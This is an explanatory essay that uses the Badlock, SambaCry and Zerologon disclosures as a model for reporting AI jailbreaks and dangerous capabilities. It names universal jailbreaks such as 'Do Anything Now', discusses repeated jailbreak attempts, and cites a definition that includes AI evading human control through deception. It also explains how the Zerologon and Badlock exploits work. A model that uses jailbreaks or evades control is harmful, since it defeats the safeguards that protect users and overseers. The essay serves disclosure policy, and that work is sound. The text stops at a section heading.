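# Samba and Zerologon Vulnerability Disclosure as a Model for Disclosing AI Jailbreaks and Dangerous Capabilities

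## What is coordinated disclosure, and what would it cover in AI?

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way of handling a dangerous flaw in software. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and the parties publish the details on an agreed schedule, normally once a fix is ready. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. The parties wait because, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*, knowledge of a flaw helps attackers when the people running the software can't yet do anything about it. They eventually publish because people rarely hurry to install a fix for a problem they haven't been told about.

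AI companies now get reports that look similar, but they have no comparable routine for handling them. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, US officials heard in June 2026 that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then cut off public access. CNAS attributed much of the trouble to the lack of an institutionalised process. Software security has had one for decades, so it is the obvious field to borrow from.

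### Vulnerabilities, patches and scores

A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a product that lets an attacker read data, change data or put a system out of action. The definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) also includes, more loosely, conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A *patch* is replacement code that removes the weakness. The vendor, the organisation that makes the product, writes the patch once, and every customer can install an identical copy.

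CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of known flaws. Each entry has an identifier made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2014-12345, a sample from the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*. Organisations authorised by the program, many of them vendors, assign these identifiers so that a vendor, a hospital and a newspaper can be sure they are talking about the same flaw. Speakers at a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July stressed that CVE is a naming system and that only a small fraction of its entries call for urgent action. The catalogue gained 48,171 entries in 2025, and the engineer Jerry Gamblin expects about 70,000 for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

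People commonly judge a flaw's severity by its Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, which runs from 0 to 10. In the current versions, scores up to 3.9 count as low, up to 6.9 as medium, up to 8.9 as high, and anything from 9.0 as critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score reflects the flaw's built-in characteristics, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether a given organisation runs the product. A high score can also reflect missing information, because the NVD's stated practice is to assume the worst and enter a 10.0 when a vendor announces a flaw but gives no details.

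### The steps, with dates

CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* divides coordinated disclosure into phases and assigns each to a role. A finder, often an outside researcher, discovers the flaw and reports it privately to the vendor. If the vendor is hard to reach or the flaw concerns several vendors, the finder can instead report it to a *coordinator*, a third party such as CERT/CC that passes the report to everyone affected and arranges publication. The vendor then checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is compared with the other reports in its queue.

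Meanwhile, those who know of the flaw agree to keep its details secret for a period called an *embargo*. The CVE rules list an embargo as a common element of disclosure policies but don't impose one, so the parties must agree on its length themselves. During the embargo, the vendor writes and tests a fix, and the finder may confirm that it works. An advisory follows, which is a public notice that describes the flaw and gives its CVE number, the affected versions and instructions for what to install. Finally, the organisations that CERT/CC calls deployers must apply the fix to their own systems.

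One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a cloud provider may be both vendor and deployer. It then writes the fix and installs it on its own machines, so its customers don't have to do anything.

An invented case puts dates on the sequence:

| Date | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A researcher finds a flaw in a file-server program | Discovery |
| 4 March | The researcher writes to the vendor in confidence | Private report |
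| 9 March | The vendor reproduces the flaw; both sides agree to stay silent until 12 May | Validation, embargo |
| 12 May | The vendor releases a patch and a public notice | Fix, advisory |
| 14 May | A bank installs the patch | Installation |
| 30 June | A hospital installs the patch | Installation |

The *fix gap* is the time between a flaw becoming known and a fix becoming available, which here is 71 days, from 2 March to 12 May. The *installation gap* is the time between a fix becoming available and its installation on an affected system, which is 2 days for the bank and 49 for the hospital. A flaw in one product therefore has one fix gap but a separate installation gap for each affected machine. Some installation gaps never close because people have forgotten that the machine exists.

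During the embargo, few people know of the flaw and most attackers do not, so the main danger is a leak. A leak on 20 April would have given attackers 22 days in which no patch existed. After 12 May the flaw is public, and the hospital's safety depends on whether it installs the patch. The patch even helps attackers a little, since they can compare the new code with the old to find the weakness.

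### Why one flaw can hit several vendors

The best-known test cases for this practice include Badlock (2016), SambaCry (2017) and Zerologon (2020). All three concern the systems that let office computers share files and log in. Server Message Block (SMB) is a protocol, or set of rules for exchanging messages, that lets applications read and write files on a remote server. Windows uses it, and Microsoft lists several versions of Unix among the other systems that offer it. Samba, first released in 1992, is a free, open-source program that implements SMB so that Linux and similar systems can share files and printers with Windows machines. Samba can also act as a *domain controller*, the server that checks who is logging on to a Windows domain (a group of computers and user accounts managed together). An attacker who takes over the domain controller can in effect act as any user on the network.

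Microsoft and the Samba developers write separate code, so a programming mistake by one side, such as SambaCry, makes only that side's product vulnerable. If the mistake is in a shared protocol, every product that implements the protocol faithfully will reproduce it. Zerologon was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Netlogon protocol, which Samba had also implemented. No vendor can publish such a flaw alone without exposing the other vendors' customers, so they have to prepare their patches in parallel and release them together. Under the CVE rules, each vulnerable product gets its own number if there is a secure way to use the shared protocol; otherwise, a single number covers them all.

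### Ordinary bugs in AI products

The *developer* of an AI model is the organisation that trains it. A *deployer* is an organisation, often a different firm, that runs a model or offers it inside its own product or service. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic develops Claude, but people also use Claude inside products such as the coding tool Cursor. A report that names only the model leaves out much of what a developer needs to fix a problem.

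A developer that keeps a model on its own servers resembles the cloud provider above and can, at least in principle, change the model for all users at once. The developer of an *open-weight* model lacks that control because anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run or alter them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so they are too capable to ignore. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found their misuse harder to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for safeguards that still work after a model has been shared and modified, but acknowledges that the methods are at an early stage.

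Many failures in AI products are ordinary software bugs. A chat service may show one customer's files to another, or a program that loads models may run malicious code hidden in a model file. Existing disclosure practice covers these bugs. The CVE rules forbid assigning or refusing a CVE number solely because of the type of technology, and they explicitly mention artificial intelligence. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVE numbers to important, exploitable flaws in the software it distributes, and asks people who find flaws to keep them confidential until a remedy is in place. Its policy excludes jailbreaks, made-up answers and other model misbehaviour, which go to separate channels. OpenAI also generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers, presumably because customers would have nothing to install.

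NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE numbers exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", whereas all models of this kind are susceptible to hostile prompts. Assigning a number to one model would restate that fact and give its users nothing to act on. NVIDIA allows a narrow exception for a model deliberately sabotaged through its training data, because then there is a specific bad file to track. As a large supplier of AI hardware and software, NVIDIA has some interest in keeping models out of vulnerability lists. But a CVE working group similarly told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The CVE rules also lend some support, since getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique does not normally count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective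 or badly implemented.

The line is less firm than it sounds. Longpre and colleagues define an AI *flaw* as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This resembles the looser half of the CVE definition, with safety added. A developer that trains its model to refuse help with cyberattacks has such a policy, and a prompt that extracts the help anyway breaches it. Jailbreaks therefore seem to qualify as flaws fairly easily, though NVIDIA's point about repair is harder to answer.

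### Jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the method of attack from the harm it produces. For instance, an attacker can use role-play, a method, to seek either weapons instructions or hate speech. CNAS distinguishes *universal* jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests, from non-universal ones, which work for a single prompt or a handful. The "Do Anything Now" text, which early users of ChatGPT could attach to almost any question, is an example of a universal jailbreak.

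A *jailbreak class* is a family of jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness, often in models from several developers. It is the closest AI equivalent to a flaw in a shared protocol. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, observes that a flaw in one system is often present in similar systems, and that a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest uninformed. Unlike developers who implement SMB, however, AI developers have no common specification in which the error could be corrected. Longpre and Appel also want reports to state how often the bad output appears. A fix may only reduce a jailbreak's success rate, for example from three attempts in ten to one in a hundred, whereas a patch can close a hole in a file server completely.

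A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, that could cause serious harm if misused. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal to adapt the software disclosure procedure to such findings, takes its working definition from a 2023 US executive order, which gave three examples: making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier for non-experts to obtain, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of flaws, and evading human control through deception. Many experts interviewed for the paper thought definitions of this kind were too vague. According to the paper, developers who are unsure what counts may flood the recipients with reports or send too few.

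A model with a dangerous capability is not malfunctioning. Such capabilities are called "dual-use" because the same skill can help an attacker find a hole in a bank's software or help the bank find it first. The 2024 proposal therefore has a coordinator pass reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies that can prepare for the threat, whereas software disclosure relies on the vendor for a patch.

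Jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities are often found together, and people confuse them. The severity of a jailbreak depends heavily on what the model can do, so a jailbreak that is a nuisance on a weak model is an emergency on one that can break into company networks. But the remedies are different. A developer can try to block a jailbreak on its own service without removing the underlying capability. If thousands of people have already downloaded an open-weight model with a dangerous capability, no developer can remove it from their copies.

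How well the software procedure suits AI depends on which of its steps need a discrete fix that people can copy and install. A private report does not obviously need one, provided the recipient can act on it. An embargo is more awkward, because in software it normally ends when the patch is released. An advisory with no remedy informs attackers and defenders alike, and the installation step requires a fix by definition. For a jailbreak, the fix might be a new filter on requests and answers, retraining, or a change in who may use the model, but for a dangerous capability there may be no fix.

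## What did Badlock and SambaCry show about announcing and installing fixes?

Badlock and SambaCry were flaws that programmers could patch, so they show how coordinated disclosure works under conditions that suit it. Several of the same Samba developers worked on both, thirteen months apart. Most of the trouble with Badlock came in the three weeks before the patch, when the public knew that a flaw existed but not what it was. The trouble with SambaCry came after the patch was released, because it had to pass through other companies before it reached many of the machines that attackers wanted.

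### How one packet led to Badlock

In June 2015 Microsoft held an event at which vendors tested their products against one another. Testers from the security company Codenomicon brought a *fuzzer*, a tool that sends a program malformed data to see what breaks. According to Red Hat, a Linux company whose engineers were there, one packet from the fuzzer exposed an error in Samba. The error was in Samba's handling of DCE/RPC, a protocol that lets one computer ask another to run a function, such as looking up a user.

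Stefan Metzmacher, a Samba developer at the German firm SerNet, reviewed the first patches and kept finding more problems. In his conference talk *Badlock*, Metzmacher (2016) counted about 20 classes of problem and 94 patches for this first flaw alone. He and Jeremy Allison, a Samba developer at Google, also began to wonder whether other products had a related weakness, and in July Metzmacher found one in Windows.

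When two machines open a DCE/RPC connection, they agree on a level of protection. At the higher levels, every message carries a cryptographic check that reveals tampering, and the machines may also encrypt the contents. At a lower level, they verify the user's identity only at the start and don't check later messages. Metzmacher found that an attacker who could intercept the traffic (a *man in the middle*) could force a connection down to the lower level and then make requests in the user's name. If an administrator logged on to the domain controller through a router the attacker controlled, the attacker could do much of what the administrator is allowed to do, including copying the database of all the organisation's accounts.

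Metzmacher wrote a program that did this to a Windows domain and obtained the full database, including its secret keys. He and Allison reported the flaw to Microsoft on 31 July 2015. Metzmacher then realised that domains run on Samba were vulnerable too.

The patches came out on 12 April 2016, 256 days after the report. For Windows, Metzmacher proposed a very simple change to fix the urgent problem. He and Microsoft also discussed more thorough changes, but postponed them because they failed tests of whether existing Windows functions still worked. Samba needed far more repair. Metzmacher decided that all its protocols needed an audit, and Red Hat says going through the code took almost ten months. At first he did most of the work alone, putting in about three months of full-time labour over nine months. He then did another two months' worth in March 2016. The resulting patch for the newest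 version of Samba added 14,582 lines, removed 5,037, and fixed eight numbered flaws, including Badlock itself.

The Samba Team supported only its three latest release series, but Red Hat had promised some customers updates for much older versions. Engineers from Red Hat, SUSE (another Linux company) and SerNet therefore shared the work of adapting the patches. They could not repair one of the flaws in Samba 3.0 without substantial new development. Allison warned companies that had written their own versions of the protocols, including Apple, Oracle and Huawei. The developers kept details out of unencrypted email and the public bug tracker. Red Hat had its packages ready ten minutes before the embargo ended.

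The details don't seem to have leaked, even though many people were involved. A coordinator had little to do with this. The CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Windows and Samba may allow spoofing of authenticated users ("Badlock")* (2016) lists 25 March 2016 as the date Microsoft and Samba were notified, almost eight months after the two began working together. Metzmacher and Allison knew whom to call, which an outside researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' products often would not.

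### Three weeks of public notice

SerNet made the flaw's existence public on 22 March 2016. In its *Severe bug announcement* (2016), SerNet gave the release date and said the flaw affected almost all versions of Windows and Samba. It withheld the details, predicted that exploits would follow soon after publication, and mentioned its own commercial product, SAMBA+, among the software due for a fix. The flaw already had a name, a logo and a website, badlock.org. Johannes Loxen, SerNet's chief executive, had registered the address on 11 March, according to *Bad Luck Over The Upcoming Badlock Vulnerability?* by the security blogger jericho (2016).

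Critics charged that SerNet had given attackers a three-week head start. Jericho argued that naming Windows and Samba together narrowed the search to what the two had in common, and that thousands of capable people could now look for the flaw. David Litchfield, a security researcher, put the odds of a leak or an independent discovery at 15 to 1. People also searched for clues in the name. Threatpost, a security news site, reported that some had found a file in Samba's code called lock.c, written by Metzmacher, with an odd comment about having to "lie about the length" of something. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Threatpost that a skilled attacker might have enough information to find the flaw. He pointed out that defenders still didn't know which network ports to watch or whether the flaw affected only servers.

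Some also suspected SerNet's motives, because the company sells support for Samba. Loxen conceded in a tweet, later deleted, that the early announcement was good marketing.

SerNet answered on badlock.org that it had weighed secrecy against warning and chosen to warn. Attackers would learn a great deal from the patches, it said, so administrators needed people on hand to install them the same day. Metzmacher also cited the size of the patches, and said the public date had helped by finally getting more Samba developers and their employers interested in testing the code. Andrew Storms of the security firm New Context, who had been upset when Microsoft restricted its advance notices to paying customers in 2015, told Threatpost that even a few days' warning lets managers line up staff and test systems.

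The clues did not point to the flaw. Badlock had nothing to do with file locking, and SerNet told The Register's *Bug hype haters gonna hate hate hate* (2016) that the name was generic. Jericho had bet on a flaw in SMB, the file-sharing protocol, but Microsoft (2016) stated that SMB itself was not vulnerable. Microsoft also knew of no attacks when it released the patch. The head start therefore did no visible harm, but SerNet was somewhat lucky, because a more descriptive name might have sent searchers to the right part of the code.

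Dan Kaminsky, who had coordinated the repair of a serious flaw in the internet's naming system in 2008, raised a stronger objection when he asked, "What's the call to action other than to pay attention?" The announcement gave Windows administrators almost nothing extra to do. They would have been patching on 12 April anyway, because it was the second Tuesday of the month, when Microsoft releases its patches.

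Samba users could prepare for the Badlock patches by upgrading to a supported version. The Samba Team released Samba 4.4 on 22 March, the day of SerNet's announcement, and stopped supporting version 4.1, so anyone still on 4.1 would get no official patch. In a message to users that day, *Security releases ahead*, Samba's release manager, Seeger (2016), gave only the date and a link to badlock.org. About nine hours later, another developer, Bartlett (2016), advised users in a message of the same title to upgrade now so that the step to the patched version would be smaller. Badlock.org carried a similar caution, but not everyone noticed. Six days after the patches came out, a reader in the discussion of LWN's *How Badlock was discovered and fixed* (2016) asked whether anybody had told users of 4.1 to upgrade. A Samba developer replied that Bartlett had, and that SerNet, not the Samba Team,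 was responsible for the website.

The notice helped at least one organisation in the way SerNet had hoped. On 4 April, eight days before the release, a user running Samba 4.1 on Debian Linux production servers asked the Debian package maintainers where to get a supported version. Bartlett (2016), in *Samba and badlock in Debian*, suggested adapting a newer release. Without the announcement, the user would probably not have found out until patch day that they needed a supported version.

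Even if nobody finds the flaw early, advance notice that gives defenders nothing useful to do sets attackers searching and takes up defenders' time. Bartlett's message to Samba users justified these drawbacks far better than the Badlock logo did, and it didn't need to hint at where the flaw was. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, later adopted a less detailed form of early notice.

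### Was Badlock as bad as SerNet had promised?

Microsoft rated Badlock "Important", its second-highest rating. The Register renamed it "Sadlock". Michael Gorelik of the security firm Morphisec told the publication that an attacker would already need to be inside the network and able to intercept traffic, and that the fuss had drawn attention away from dozens of worse flaws. Rapid7's *On Badlock for Samba (CVE-2016-2118) and Windows (CVE-2016-0128)* similarly argued that anyone able to use Badlock could probably do something worse by other means. Rapid7, which sells security software, still recommended patching promptly. That summer Badlock won the prize for most over-hyped bug at the Pwnie Awards, the security field's annual and mostly mocking prizes. Pwnie Awards' *The 2016 Pwnie Winner For Most Over-Hyped Bug* (2016) dismissed it as a "Denial of Service bug", meaning one that merely knocks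 a server out, a description that omits the impersonation.

Metzmacher had used Badlock to take a complete account database, and he considered it a full takeover of the network. An attacker first had to get into the traffic, but he found this less reassuring than the critics did, because a router with unpatched software might well provide a way in. Red Hat complained that outsiders had scored each of the eight flaws in isolation from its written description, even though one was in a component that most of the code behind the other seven relied on. Red Hat's *Badlock Security flaw in Samba* (2016) rated Badlock itself Important, as Microsoft did, but rated some of the accompanying flaws Critical. CERT/CC gave Badlock a CVSS base score of 8.8.

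These assessments conflict less than they appear to. Badlock was hard to exploit but devastating if exploited, and people who focused on the difficulty disagreed with people who focused on the damage. SerNet had invited the harsher assessment by letting everyone imagine the worst for three weeks. In *What happened with Badlock* (2016), Josh Bressers, who was speaking to the press for Red Hat at the time, thought the flaw was a clever find and far from trivial to fix. He believed it would have impressed people if they had first heard of it on 12 April.

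No one seems to have reported an attack using Badlock. SerNet had several working demonstrations, but said in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft, Samba Patch “Badlock” Vulnerability* that it would not release them in the near future, though it expected others to write their own "pretty soon". Cybersecurity Help's vulnerability database entry, *Man-in-the-middle attack in Samba*, still lists no public exploit. Unreported attacks may have happened, since an interception inside a private network could go unnoticed, but SerNet's forecast of quick exploitation looks wrong.

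The patches themselves caused some problems. Samba had to replace its first fixed version, 4.4.1, with 4.4.2 because 4.4.1 broke something that had worked before. Other faults, including broken communication with domain controllers in some setups, lasted until 2 May. Deslauriers (2016), in *Call for testing*, told users of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, that the fixes were "massive" and that two Ubuntu releases would therefore move to a newer version of Samba. Three weeks later Deslauriers (2016), in *Ubuntu alert USN-2950-3 (samba)*, had to announce fixes for problems the update had caused. Administrators evidently did need time and staff for this update, but most had no patch to test until the day it was released, so the advance notice only let them set aside time for it.

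### SambaCry and a five-line fix

SambaCry, officially CVE-2017-7494, was a simpler flaw and much easier to exploit. Anyone who could write to a shared folder could put a program file there and get the server to run it, usually with full control of the machine. According to Samba's *Remote code execution from a writable share*, every version from 3.5.0 onwards had the flaw. Version 3.5 dates from March 2010, so the flaw was seven years old when a researcher using the name steelo found it.

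Volker Lendecke, a Samba developer at SerNet, wrote the SambaCry fix on 8 May 2017. It added five lines that make the server refuse one kind of malformed name. The Samba Team released it in three new versions on 24 May, 16 days later. For people who couldn't upgrade at once, the team published a workaround that involved adding one line to Samba's configuration file and restarting Samba. The line disabled the feature the attack used, along with some functions that Windows users might expect.

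Attackers could exploit SambaCry almost immediately. *Critical Vulnerability in Samba from 3.5.0 onwards* (Mertens, 2017) reported on 25 May that HD Moore, the creator of the Metasploit collection of exploits, had said on Twitter that one line was enough to trigger the flaw. Rapid7's *Patching CVE-2017-7494 in Samba* also found exploit code circulating on Twitter at about the time the flaw became public. WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself through a flaw in Windows file sharing, had struck less than two weeks earlier, which inspired SambaCry's nickname and the fear that somebody would build a Linux equivalent.

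Rapid7 scanned the internet and found more than 104,000 systems that appeared to run a vulnerable Samba on port 445, the usual port for file sharing. Of these, 92,570, or almost 90 per cent, ran versions for which Rapid7 saw no direct patch. A scan of an older file-sharing port the next day found about 110,000 vulnerable systems, 91 per cent of them without a direct patch, though many were presumably the same machines. The Hacker News (2017) reported nearly 485,000, but that figure included every computer with Samba visible from the internet, whether vulnerable or not. None of the scans could detect devices behind a home router or an office firewall, though an attacker already on the local network could reach them.

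The Samba Team had posted source code patches for many of the older versions on its website. An engineer at a Linux company could build a new package from them, but the owner of a storage box generally could not and had to wait for the manufacturer.

### From Samba to the storage box

The same release reached users by different routes. Administrators running Samba on ordinary Linux servers get updates from their distribution, the organisation that packages Linux with other software. By 25 May Rapid7 was offering customers checks for the fixes from Ubuntu, Debian, Red Hat, SUSE and others. A server with automatic updates could be safe within a day or two of Samba's announcement.

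Samba is also inside many products whose owners have never heard of it. The most exposed were network-attached storage (NAS) devices, boxes of hard disks that share files and keep backups for a home or small office. The manufacturer builds a version of Samba into the device's *firmware* (its built-in software) and sells the device under its own brand. When a fix comes out, the manufacturer has to work out which products contain the faulty code, adapt the fix to the version it used, then test and publish new firmware before owners can install anything. A fix for a router can pass through more groups before it reaches the owner. Tintel (2017), in *samba*, added Lendecke's five lines to OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers, and Freifunk Franken, a volunteer network in Germany, copied them from there into the firmware for its own members.

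A week after Samba's release, many manufacturers were still finding out whether they were affected, according to SecurityWeek's *Vendors Investigating Impact of Samba Vulnerability*. Others had responded quickly. NetApp's *CVE-2017-7494 Samba Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in StorageGRID Products* (2017) is dated the same day as Samba's release and explains that the StorageGRID line contained Samba and ONTAP did not. Synology (2017) had to deal with every model it made. It issued updates for several generations of its system, but owners on some of the versions in between had to move to a later one to get the fix. QNAP first announced on 27 May that all its storage devices running the standard system were affected, in a notice reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *Security Vulnerabilities Affect All Qnap NAS Running QTS* (2017). It later asked customers to update the system and then install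 a separate fix (QNAP, 2017).

In *Any plans for Samba fix for CVE-2017-7494 ?*, posted on NETGEAR's forum on 25 May, PHolder (2017) asked about a patch for six devices that were technically out of support but, in the customer's view, still needed one. NETGEAR's staff replied that firmware for current models was already out, and they published versions for the older models within five days, although they could have declined. Western Digital was much slower, and its *New Release* (2017) provided a fix for one of its My Cloud storage devices at the end of November.

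| Product | Fix available | Days after Samba's release |
|---|---|---|
| Samba | 24 May 2017 | 0 |
| Synology, current systems | 25 May 2017 | 1 |
| NETGEAR ReadyNAS, current models | by 25 May 2017 | 1 |
| NETGEAR ReadyNAS, older models | 30 May 2017 | 6 |
| QNAP | 2 June 2017 | 9 |
| Western Digital My Cloud EX2 Ultra | 28 November 2017 | 188 |

Samba's fix gap closed on 24 May, but each storage device has its own fix gap. The owner of a My Cloud EX2 Ultra had no firmware to install for six months, until November, although the flaw and an exploit for it were public. The owner probably didn't know about the flaw. Western Digital's *My Cloud Firmware Version 04.05.00-334* (2019), from March 2019, again lists SambaCry among the flaws that a My Cloud update resolves. Perhaps an earlier fix had been partial, or had never reached those models.

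The workaround could in principle have protected devices until a patch arrived, but it required editing a configuration file that many owners of storage boxes would never have seen. Synology told customers who wanted an immediate workaround to contact the company. CIRCL (2017), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, advised people whose device had no patch yet to turn off Windows file sharing if they didn't need it, but file sharing is often the reason people own a storage box.

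### Who attacked, and when

The security company Kaspersky runs *honeypots*, decoy machines that record attacks. *SambaCry is coming*, published on Kaspersky's Securelist site, reports that these honeypots captured the first attack using SambaCry on 30 May 2017, six days after Samba released its fix and three days before QNAP released its own. The intruders installed a program that used the victim's processor to generate the cryptocurrency Monero, and left themselves a way back in.

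By 8 June the attackers' account had taken in about $5,500. The first payment, though, had arrived on 30 April, more than three weeks before the flaw was public. The attackers may have known of SambaCry early, but it seems more likely that they were already infecting machines by some other method and added SambaCry when it appeared. They had therefore earned at most about $5,500 through this flaw. Kaspersky did not know how many machines they had infected.

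Later attackers focused on storage devices. Trend Micro's *ELF_SHELLBIND.A* (2017), dated 4 July, describes a malicious program that ran on processor types common in small appliances and gave its operators remote control of the device. In December, *The StorageCrypt ransomware is the last malware in order of time exploiting* (Paganini, 2017) reported on ransomware that encrypted the files on storage boxes and demanded between 0.4 and 2 bitcoins, then worth $5,000 to $25,000. The victims included owners of Western Digital's My Cloud devices, some of which had received their fix only eight days before the report. How far the criminals relied on SambaCry is uncertain. TrueNAS, a competing storage maker with an interest in reassuring its own customers, called the facts "somewhat confusing" in *StorageCrypter Ransomware* (2017).

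No worm on WannaCry's scale followed, but somebody was using SambaCry within a week, whereas nobody is known to have used Badlock. An attacker had to intercept traffic to use Badlock but needed only a writable folder to use SambaCry. That alone could explain the difference, so it isn't good evidence that SerNet's publicity helped. Ullrich thought that flaws with names and logos probably get patched faster, but he said in 2016 that he had seen no study with hard numbers.

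SambaCry shows that a released fix protects nobody until it is installed, and that the people who write the fix have little influence over when that happens. The Samba Team could not install its five-line fix on storage devices sold by other companies, just as an AI developer cannot update downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The day after the release, Mertens predicted that many storage devices would stay vulnerable for a long time because home users don't patch them. Nearly six years later, on 30 March 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added SambaCry to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, according to Patch Day Alert's *2017's other wormable file-share RCE, the one nobody remembers* (2026). CISA only started the catalogue in 2021, so the date doesn't prove a new wave of attacks. According to the blog, such an old flaw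 still matters because people buy a storage device, put it in a cupboard and rarely, if ever, update it.

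## What did Zerologon show about staged fixes and government orders?

Zerologon (CVE-2020-1472) was a more dangerous flaw than SambaCry, but this time two organisations had power over whether the fix was installed. Microsoft could make its domain controllers refuse connections from devices that didn't meet a new standard, and the US government could order its own agencies to patch within days. Both did so within six months of Microsoft releasing the first patch on 11 August 2020.

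### A login that succeeds once in 256 tries

Computers in a Windows domain use the Netlogon protocol to prove their identity to the domain controller and to change their own passwords. Tom Tervoort, of the Dutch security firm Secura, found a lesser flaw in the protocol in 2019 and kept looking, partly because he knew of no published audit of it. *Zerologon* (Tervoort, 2020) traced the new flaw to a misuse of encryption in the login procedure.

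At login, the computer and the domain controller each send the other a random 8-byte number called a challenge. Each side mixes the two challenges with a secret derived from the computer's password, which gives both the same session key. The computer encrypts its own challenge with this key and sends the result. The domain controller does the same calculation and accepts the login if the results match. An impostor who doesn't know the password would have to guess all eight bytes, and a guess should have a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of being right, or about one in 18 billion billion.

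Netlogon's encryption method, AES-CFB8, encrypts a message one byte at a time. For each byte, it encrypts a 16-byte block and combines the first byte of the result with the next byte of the message to produce an output byte. To form the next block, it drops the first byte of the current block and adds the output byte to the end. The starting block is supposed to be random, but the Netlogon specification fixed it at sixteen zero bytes.

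Suppose an attacker picks a challenge of eight zero bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so encrypting the all-zero block gives a first byte of zero for about one session key in 256. Combining that zero with the first zero of the challenge gives an output byte of zero. The block then still contains only zeros, so the other seven output bytes are also zero. An attacker who answers with eight zero bytes will therefore be right about once in 256 tries, without knowing the password or the key.

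The domain controller picks a new challenge for every attempt, so each attempt has a new session key and an independent 1/256 chance of success. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is therefore 1 − (255/256)ⁿ. Tervoort found that 256 attempts took about three seconds, which gives the approximate times below.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.01 seconds |
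| 10 | 3.8% | 0.1 seconds |
| 100 | 32.4% | 1 second |
| 256 | 63.3% | 3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 98.0% | 12 seconds |
| 2,000 | 99.96% | 23 seconds |

The attacker's chance of success passes one half at the 178th try. Windows did not lock computer accounts after failed logins, so the attacker could keep trying. A limit of ten tries would have kept the chance below 4 per cent.

The same formula applies to any repeatable attack whose attempts are independent, with 1/256 replaced by the chance of success per attempt. A jailbreak with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt would have a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. The Netlogon logins were independent because each used a fresh challenge, but repeated prompts to one model may not be.

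Once logged in, the attacker still didn't know the session key and so couldn't encrypt messages, but encryption was optional and the attacker could decline it. The attacker could then use the same trick with zeros to give the domain controller's account an empty password, log in as the domain controller, and copy the password data of every user in the domain, including the administrators. The attack required only a connection to the domain controller. Tervoort's examples of possible attackers were a malicious insider and someone who had plugged a device into an office network port.

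### How Badlock had protected Samba

Samba had the same flaw because it implemented the same protocol. According to Samba's *Unauthenticated domain takeover via netlogon ("ZeroLogon")*, the flaw directly affected only servers acting as domain controllers, not those that only shared files. Versions 4.7 and below were vulnerable unless an administrator had changed the "server schannel" setting to "yes". This requires a secure channel, so Samba refuses unencrypted Netlogon connections. Version 4.8, released in March 2018, made this the default, and versions from then on were vulnerable only if someone had loosened the setting.

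In *Samba and CVE-2020-1472 ("Zerologon")*, Bagnall (2020), a Samba developer, believed the team had changed the default because Badlock had made them more aware of flaws in protocols. He particularly credited Stefan Metzmacher with "[sort of] fixing this bug two years before its discovery". The long audit that followed Badlock was expensive, but it seems to have helped in this case.

Samba was fortunate to have this protection, because nobody had warned its developers. Microsoft had released its Badlock patch jointly with Samba, but it released its Zerologon patch alone. Bagnall complained that Microsoft's notice was "very sparse on detail" and that Samba's usual channel for questions about Microsoft protocols had produced little more. Samba's advisory says the flaw "was not successfully reported" to the team before it became public, so it is unclear whether anyone tried. CERT/CC notified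 Samba only on 15 September, five weeks after Microsoft's patch, and most other vendors two days later, according to its *Microsoft Windows Netlogon Remote Protocol (MS-NRPC) uses insecure AES-CFB8 initialization vector* (2020).

The Samba developers therefore had to assess the flaw after the details were public. On 16 September, Bartlett (2020) told a user in *Does CVE-2020-1472 impact samba AD domains?* that he had spent the afternoon examining the code and expected the effect on older versions to be "catastrophic". Two days later, *Samba 4.12.7, 4.11.13 and 4.10.18 Security Releases Available* (Seeger, 2020) announced the fixed versions. They included the check against suspicious challenges that Microsoft had added to Windows and had by then explained to the Samba Team. They also let administrators exempt individual machines from the secure channel requirement, because some organisations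 depended on products that couldn't meet it.

### Windows first, older devices later

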